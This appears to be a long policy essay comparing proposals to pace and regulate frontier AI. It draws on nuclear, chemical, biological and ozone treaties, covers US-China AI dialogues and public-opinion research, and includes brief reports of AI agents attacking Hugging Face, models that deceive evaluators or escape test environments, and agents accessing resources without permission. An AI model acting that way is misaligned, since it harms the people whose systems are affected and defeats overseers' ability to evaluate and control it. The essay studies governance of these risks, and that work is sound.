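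Anthropic is testing weaker versions of some of these rules on itself. It delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for capabilities research. In the example with tenfold acceleration, a 14-day wait would lengthen development from 12 days to about 25. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier the same month.

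Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports most of the principles but doubts they would have much effect. He argues that companies could game a risk report if they wanted to. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and works from another. If so, California's requirement to publish a framework has already produced some of the compliance theatre that Kasirzadeh hoped measurable standards would reduce. He also worries that compulsory tests might change very little, because the major companies already test their models before release.

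Early experience with embedded evaluators is mixed. Mowshowitz says companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Diario TI, relaying a TechCrunch report, says METR found that Anthropic's rate of capability progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company was using its own AI, but that Anthropic held back much of the evidence for commercial reasons. The public learned something important but had to take much of it on trust, which the evaluators were supposed to make unnecessary.

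People who agree that AI harms should be handled separately can still disagree about which level of government should handle each one. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override the states on matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but not on frontier models. Anthropic's June framework proposed nearly the reverse, with federal law taking over frontier safety once that law was strong enough and the states keeping child safety.

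Anthropic's lobbying makes its position harder to determine. Diario TI reports that the draft bill the company circulated in October sought to override state laws, in contrast with the November essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, said that the company lobbies for minimal oversight, regardless of what it writes in its essays. For a legislator, the draft bill is probably a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic would accept.

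### Proposals with narrower or different aims

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own plan for limiting superintelligence hours after Amodei's November essay. The plan relies on standards that companies would agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role. It also proposes a common measure of capability, based on how well a model predicts text, which could partly answer Lambert's complaint that nobody can measure the frontier.

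Pacing can also target a single harm. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear in a country. It focuses on minimising existential risk, while acknowledging that people might want to pace AI for other reasons. This aim is much narrower than Amodei's, but the policy tools could be nearly the same.

Fist and Khan are more cautious in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, and were responding to an open letter on pacing from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. They recommend preparing the option to slow automated AI research, through measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They want this one activity under control because of several possible harms.

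The columnist Ezra Klein's proposal is narrower still and concerns AI systems that write their own code. The rule would target an activity. That activity would need a careful definition, because programmers already use AI to write a lot of ordinary software, including much of the software inside AI companies.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's essay on his blog, writes in his introduction that AI may kill most people by designing viruses, and that it may hardly matter whether a cult, a lone individual or a rogue AI agent releases them. This is a problem for narrow goals, because a law about loose systems would cover only the rogue agent, while Amodei's lists cover all three.

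In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders offer the Democrats a much broader platform of curbing the power of big technology companies, building AI that works for everyone, and giving people control over where others use it. The harms they name include inequality, pollution, higher electricity prices and the exploitation of workers and consumers. Their plan is a multi-part regime in both senses, and it starts from harms that voters can already see.

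Some of its rules would be easy to verify. For example, states that receive certain federal grants would have to make their cities sign binding agreements with data-centre developers that include a minimum yearly payment for each megawatt-hour of electricity. An inspector could check that payment with a meter reading and a bank statement, but nobody has a method nearly as simple for checking that a model won't escape.

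## What past and present international agreements show

A government can send its own officials to read a data centre's electricity meter. Under a treaty, it may have to admit officials from a rival country, and negotiators have sometimes narrowed a treaty's goal to avoid such inspections.

### The nuclear tests that outsiders could detect

In 1958, when radioactive fallout in milk was alarming the public, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending all nuclear tests. Each side could detect the other's tests in the air without cooperation, because the wind carried the debris across borders. Underground tests were much harder to identify because seismometer readings often didn't show whether a tremor came from a small explosion or an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

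The United States first asked for about 20 visits a year but lowered its request to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who thought inspectors would spy, offered two or three. To see why the gap mattered, suppose, with invented numbers, that seismometers record 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit seven of the 100 sites at random have a 53% chance of reaching at least one secret test, and those who visit three have a 27% chance. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious sites, but a cheat would still have much better odds against three visits than against seven.

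In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and agreed on the rest of a test ban in under two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It has no inspections, since each country could monitor the others with its own instruments. The three countries stopped testing in the air, but moved their tests underground and carried out more than a thousand there. France and China stayed outside the treaty and continued testing in the air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty succeeded as a way to reduce fallout but achieved very little as a way to slow the arms race.

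In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a limit similar to a cap on the size of training runs. For years afterward, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. Much of their evidence was misleading, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock at the American site in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were. The two countries measured each other's explosions on site in 1988, and the treaty took effect in 1990. A compute threshold could cause similar disputes if outsiders had to infer the size of a training run from indirect signs such as power use.

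A ban on all tests followed in 1996, with a worldwide network of sensors and a right to inspect suspicious sites. It has never taken effect, because the United States, China and others haven't ratified it.

This history complicates David Krueger's argument that stopping an activity is easier than regulating it. Negotiators could verify the partial test ban but couldn't agree on how to verify a complete one, which included the tests that were easiest to hide. Krueger could reply that he wants to eliminate AI chips and the factories that make them, which would be more like eliminating the bombs than banning the tests.

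The comparison with AI has other limits. A nuclear test in the air scatters debris across a hemisphere, but a training run leaves no comparable evidence. The superpowers also gave up little in 1963, because they could continue most of their weapons work underground. A country that gave up large training runs might have no substitute nearly as good.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Diplomats originally dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which governments were more willing to give up because few generals expected them to win battles. The United States renounced them in 1969, the Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Narrowing the goal had at least succeeded in getting governments to sign a treaty.

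The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Members of the convention later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss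 cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

An agreement on loose systems could easily end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, with a goal nobody objects to and no means of checking compliance. AI shares some of the convention's difficulties, since a model, like a laboratory, can help make either vaccines or weapons. But governments would have different reasons to cheat. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, whereas no government is likely to want a system that it can't stop. A government would more probably break an agreement on loose systems by skipping expensive precautions to stay ahead, and its officials might believe they were complying. Frontier training also needs thousands of chips, which gives inspectors more to look for than a fermenter in a vaccine plant does. However, companies and armies value AI far more than generals in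 1972 valued biological weapons, so governments will find it harder to give anything up.

Agreement on chemical weapons took two decades longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Each member declares its stocks and factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the stocks being destroyed and visit private chemical plants. A member can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, although no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years. To get agreement, negotiators let police keep tear gas and let members cover sensitive equipment unrelated to weapons during inspections.

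Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose. Three lists of named chemicals determine how closely inspectors check the factories that handle them. The lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The attack was still illegal under the general definition, and members added the Novichoks to the lists the following year. An AI treaty could copy this design by defining the harm broadly and giving inspectors a list of measurable proxies that members update.

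By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. They were less successful with chemicals that members hid. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had since attacked people with sarin and chlorine.

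The convention is good evidence that companies can admit foreign inspectors without losing their secrets. It is weaker evidence that inspectors could do the same job for AI. A chemist can identify sarin from a sample, and its danger doesn't change over time, but tests may miss a model's dangerous abilities, and further training can add new ones. The negotiators also finished just after the Cold War, when both superpowers were ready to destroy most of their chemical weapons.

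### Starting with eight chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging example for people who want to start with a small agreement. Scientists had found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The original protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, chemicals used to put out fires. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of the CFCs over about a decade and to freeze their use of the halons. Negotiators left out other ozone-depleting chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, and gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

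Within five years, the members had replaced the halving with an almost complete phase-out and added several more chemicals. The protocol now covers nearly 100 chemicals, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting ones. Its procedures made this growth easier. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for every member, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

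Members report each year how much of the chemicals they make, import and export. A fund pays for poorer countries to comply. Early members agreed not to trade the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join. Anyone with the right instruments can check the results by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, and further work traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

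For almost 30 years, the Montreal Protocol grew by adding chemicals to its controls, always to protect the ozone layer. In 2016, after decades of working together, its members addressed a second harm by agreeing to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do little damage to ozone. An AI safety policy aimed at one harm could develop in the same way, starting with a few measurable activities and adding more as researchers learn which ones matter.

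But the ozone problem was unusually easy. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and they were already developing substitutes. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official estimate that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs. Acting alone would still have been worth more than $1 trillion to the country, so it had little reason to cheat. Leading AI countries see no such substitute for frontier models, and each fears that its rival will overtake it.

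### What governments have agreed about AI

Most international texts on AI cover many subjects and require very little. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns and also mentioned bias and privacy. They promised to study the risks together and meet again. The declaration set no thresholds and did not require any country to change its laws, so governments had little to object to.

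At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. China took part but didn't sign that statement. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly had adopted a broad American resolution on safe AI without a vote. China co-sponsored the resolution, but it covered only civilian AI and wasn't binding.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced an even broader text, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covered safety alongside access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

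Britain and the Trump administration refused for different reasons. Britain wanted more about security, which a narrow agreement on catastrophic risk might have provided. The Trump administration disliked international regulation in general and might have refused a narrow text too if it had contained real duties.

Governments have also written a broad, binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, although a signature commits a country to little until it ratifies. Negotiators exempted national security and allowed each country to decide how to apply the principles to private companies. These concessions let the treaty cover a wide range of harms, but they leave out many of the cases in which a frontier model could cause a disaster.

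Talks between the United States and China have been narrower. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz.

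That statement is the closest the two powers have come to accepting a narrow AI goal, and campaigners for AI "red lines" have asked for much the same rule. Neither leader had to give up anything he wanted, because neither was proposing to let software launch nuclear weapons. They didn't have to accept inspections either. An inspector would need to see how each country's nuclear command system works, which is among the last things a government would show a rival.

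### The incident channel

In September 2026 the two countries held the first round of a new AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a Chinese state media account, reports that Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese account describes it as being about the risks and benefits of AI.

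US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, gave more detail in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. But public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

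Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks as well as accidents during research, and said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

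The break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified under Triolo's trigger, but it might not have under Chan's unless investigators found serious damage. Triolo's is probably better for a warning system, since an alert is most useful before the harm happens, but it would also produce more alerts and reveal more about each country's AI companies.

The channel also depends on domestic law. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which reports to share. Even New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports may be far too long if an agent is spreading through another country's computers.

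None of the experts expected a comprehensive agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each side worries about helping the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, said wider cooperation is hard because AI safety is so closely tied to the contest over chips, computing power and advanced models.

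Holding the dialogue inside the trade talks creates issue linkage, though perhaps not the helpful kind. One government could offer a tariff cut in exchange for a concession on AI, but a dispute over chips could also stop the AI talks. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had already made talks on AI safety less likely, because Beijing didn't know whom in Washington to talk to.

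### The November round

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of what they agreed about AI differ. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear statement. According to China's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to keep AI under human control. That account doesn't mention military operations.

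VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation once. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would then approve every attack while the software made most of the decisions.

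The military understanding came from the leaders' summit, which was separate from the AI dialogue, so it isn't evidence that the dialogue is working. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the dialogue's next round for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The United States has also pursued agreements without China. On 16 November, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. According to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, a ministry spokeswoman replied that countries shouldn't form closed and exclusive circles. Amodei's plan begins with democracies because friendly countries can probably agree on more, but an agreement among them can't limit a race with a country it leaves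 out.

### Similar risks, different instruments

China and American AI companies now describe some dangers in similar terms. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a Chinese national committee on cybersecurity standards, lists as dangers AI that improves itself, models that deceive evaluators, and models that break out of test environments. Zhao told The Indian Express that it also calls for developers to check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it doesn't break the law.

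China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Before launch, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register its service. After launch, it has to control content, protect users and label what the AI produces. Regulators can also inspect the service's training data and algorithms. But no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside the company while it develops a model.

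| Question | China's approach | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Which advanced risks do they name? | Self-improvement, deceiving evaluators, escape from test environments | Self-improvement, loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| What brings the binding rules into effect? | Offering a service to the public | The developer's size and the model's capabilities |
| Who checks? | Government regulators | Embedded evaluators, with a government agency behind them |
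| When? | Mainly around launch and afterwards, with some duties on training data | During development and before release |
| What is the legal status? | Binding rules on services, with guidance on the advanced risks | Proposals, with some voluntary commitments |

A rule for public services gives regulators a company to hold responsible, but it works less well for models that anyone can download, because publishing a model may not count as offering a service. It also wouldn't cover a model that caused harm inside a laboratory before launch. Embedded evaluators could catch that problem, but a company might limit what they see, and they can't monitor a published model on thousands of strangers' computers either.

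The American proposals are politically harder for China to copy. Zhao notes that Amodei pairs pacing with measures to keep the United States ahead, including blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. Chinese officials could share his fear of self-improving AI and still see his plan as a way to preserve the American lead. The two governments can agree on a harm but disagree about nearly every policy for preventing it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections in the test-ban talks.

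### A treaty with a condition

Some researchers have tried to write an agreement that countries could accept before agreeing on how dangerous AI is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and suggests a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

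Making a pause conditional can attract governments that disagree about whether it will be needed. Suppose a country would lose 100 points by pausing. If its government thinks there is only a 5% chance that auditors will ever call for a pause, its expected loss under a conditional treaty is five points instead of 100, plus whatever the audits cost. The government might accept that in exchange for the same promise from its rival. A government that puts the chance at 50% would accept the treaty because it expects to need the pause.

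The difficulty comes once auditors find an unacceptable risk. The sceptical country then faces the full loss of 100 points, and the leading country has the most to lose by stopping. Either could dispute the finding, as American and Soviet officials disputed the size of underground explosions. The parties to the treaty would therefore need to define "unacceptable" before anyone knows which country the condition will hurt.

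### Whether narrow goals do better

The table shows whether each of the main agreements binds its members and whether it includes both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

| Agreement | Scope | Binding? | Both the US and China? | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests, except underground | Yes | No, China stayed out | Their own instruments |
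| Biological Weapons Convention | One class of weapon | Yes | Yes | No inspection system |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One class of weapon | Yes | Yes | International inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone, and later climate | Yes | Yes | Trade records and air samples |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, after ratification | No, China hasn't signed | Members' own reports |
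| Bletchley Declaration | Many AI risks | No | Yes | No system |
| Paris statement | Many aims for AI | No | No, the US refused | No system |
| Nuclear statement of 2024 | One kind of decision | No | Yes | No system |
| Incident channel of 2026 | Serious AI incidents | No published duties | Yes | No system |

All three binding agreements that include both powers began with one harm or one class of weapon. This modestly supports narrow goals, but different cases could give a different result. The World Trade Organization's agreements bind both countries on goods, services and intellectual property, and members had to accept almost all of them as a package. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention was another large package. It has more than 160 members, but the United States has never joined, originally because it objected to the rules on deep-seabed mining.

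Narrow goals can fail too. Governments began discussing limits on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014 and still had no treaty more than a decade later. The subject was narrow, but several military powers wanted the weapons.

Negotiators may also prefer narrow treaties for easy problems. Suppose they attempt 50 narrow treaties, 40 on easy problems and ten on hard ones, and 50 broad treaties, ten on easy problems and 40 on hard ones. They succeed on 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whether the treaty is narrow or broad. They will conclude 34 narrow treaties and only 16 broad ones, so narrow treaties will look more than twice as successful even though breadth makes no difference.

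Diplomats split negotiations over biological and chemical weapons in two and quickly finished the treaty on biological weapons, which governments cared less about. The split probably helped, since the biological treaty might otherwise have waited until the 1990s. But the speed of that treaty doesn't show that they could have finished a chemical treaty just as fast by giving it a clear goal of its own.

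The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described a similar problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Countries comply with most of their treaties, but this may be because most treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. The test ban let the superpowers keep testing underground, and in the nuclear statement of 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep a power that neither wanted to hand over.

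Narrow goals seem to have won agreement somewhat more often, but the difference is probably smaller than these cases suggest. Whether the strongest countries will sign a treaty seems easier to predict from how much they would have to give up than from how narrow its goal is. They would give up very little by promising to warn each other about loose systems, but a promise to prevent them could require a leading country to slow its best companies and let foreigners watch. The two powers have agreed to nothing of that kind.

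## Surveys, experiments and statements on what people agree about

A government can slow down its own companies more easily if voters want it to, so campaigners argue about which dangers to warn voters about. Many people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and deepfake pornography, fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from those harms. If they are right, making the prevention of catastrophe the only goal may mean that nobody writes policies for the other harms.

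### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this fear on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

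Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their answers.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
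| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
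| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three of the tests would pass the usual 5% standard by chance. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

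Worrying about extinction from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about its other harms. However, the participants answered straight after reading a few headlines, whereas a real campaign lasts for years. They could also worry about every harm without giving anything up, but a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about chatbots, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to warnings about extinction, concludes from the same experiments that the distraction claim is simply untrue, which goes further than the data support.

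Whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions is harder to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. For example, critics claim that such talk increases hype and investment. They would have to show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the extra money took something away from work on present harms. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

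In a more recent example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents got few headlines, while the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, got far more. This example concerns media attention, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure. It also isn't clear that Coxon's resignation took any coverage away from the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people, so newspapers might have given it little coverage anyway.

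### How framing changes support for rules

Worry about AI only helps campaigners if it leads people to support a policy, and several experiments have examined whether it does. In one, described in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, researchers told about half of 993 respondents that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. This changed the respondents' beliefs and raised their support for restrictions on everyone, but had virtually no effect on their demand for the tools. Parents probably fear that if they give up the tools alone, other children will get ahead. AI companies often give a similar reason for not slowing down alone.

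In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those participants became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A coalition that campaigns on several harms should therefore expect companies to respond by publicizing a range of AI's benefits.

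The emotional tone of a warning may affect which policy people support. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk raised perceived risk the most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between a law about one harm and a law about several. Researchers could easily compare support for the two. They could describe the same tests and penalties to everyone, but tell half the participants that the law is meant to prevent mass deaths from an AI system that escapes human control, and tell the other half that it also covers fraud and harm to children.

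### What the polls asked

The largest collection of recent answers on AI policy is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute favours stronger regulation. It made voters choose between pairs of policies, including these:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
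| Mandatory standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% to 24% |

The standards in the first two rows were meant to address extreme risks, and the question named two of them, AI that creates bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The result shows broad support for standards that address a short list of catastrophic harms, but not whether standards that address only one of those harms would get more support. The alternative, "no regulation", was also unattractive because it left all the responsibility with users.

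Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In the institute's survey, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% wanted to ban it if it came with mandatory safeguards. Campaigners for a ban or for standards could each quote the figure that favours their position and give opposite impressions of the same survey.

Voters were most united when the institute asked them to agree or disagree with a statement. Among them, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have an off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. These figures are probably too high, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements that mention no drawbacks. They are also consistent with the finding that 21% preferred a ban to standards, since a voter might count proof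 of control as one of the standards.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing, and the two groups could easily oppose each other's bills.

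Many people also want AI to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% said AI is developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). That answer doesn't commit them to a remedy, and they could be worried about lost jobs or about AI systems escaping control. Fear of losing to China seems to weaken support for AI rules less than politicians assume. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Change Research, reports that 1,741 registered voters surveyed in February 2026 consistently preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

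Party differences are small so far. Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions. The widest gap was on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also start from the observation that AI hasn't become a strongly polarising issue. That may change if a party adopts a particular bill.

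### Which harms move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 campaign messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

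This is bad news for anyone who hopes to organize mass protests about extinction. It is weaker evidence about support for laws, because the method only ranks messages against each other. A message scores zero if everybody finds it fairly convincing but nobody finds it the best or the worst of the four. People may care more about their jobs than about rogue AI and still want rules against rogue AI.

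When people are simply asked whether a harm concerns them, the levels of concern are much closer together. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, around 60% worried about loss of control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, more people were concerned about political chaos (77%) than about permanent job losses (71%). So the public ranks jobs first only when asked in certain ways.

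Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to mobilise people around jobs and children, and expect this to create demand for "structural measures" against AI's risks in general. That expectation is the weak point, because a parent who joins a campaign after a chatbot played a role in a suicide may be satisfied with age checks, and a worker may be satisfied with wage insurance. Neither policy would help anyone stop an AI system that had escaped human control. Mobilising people around jobs may also be difficult, because the focus groups Trippenbach and colleagues ran suggest that people worried about their jobs often think it is up to them to retrain and don't connect the worry to politics.

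### Concern is high but salience is low

Pollsters measure concern about AI by asking people about it, and salience by asking what matters to them and seeing whether they mention AI. Gallup asks an open question of this second kind every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For the July 2026 round, it interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone (Gallup, 2026).

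In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the answer category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Less than half a percent of respondents named it from May to July 2026, and 1% did in August and September. With a sample of 1,200, that is a rise from fewer than six people to about 12, which could easily be chance. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

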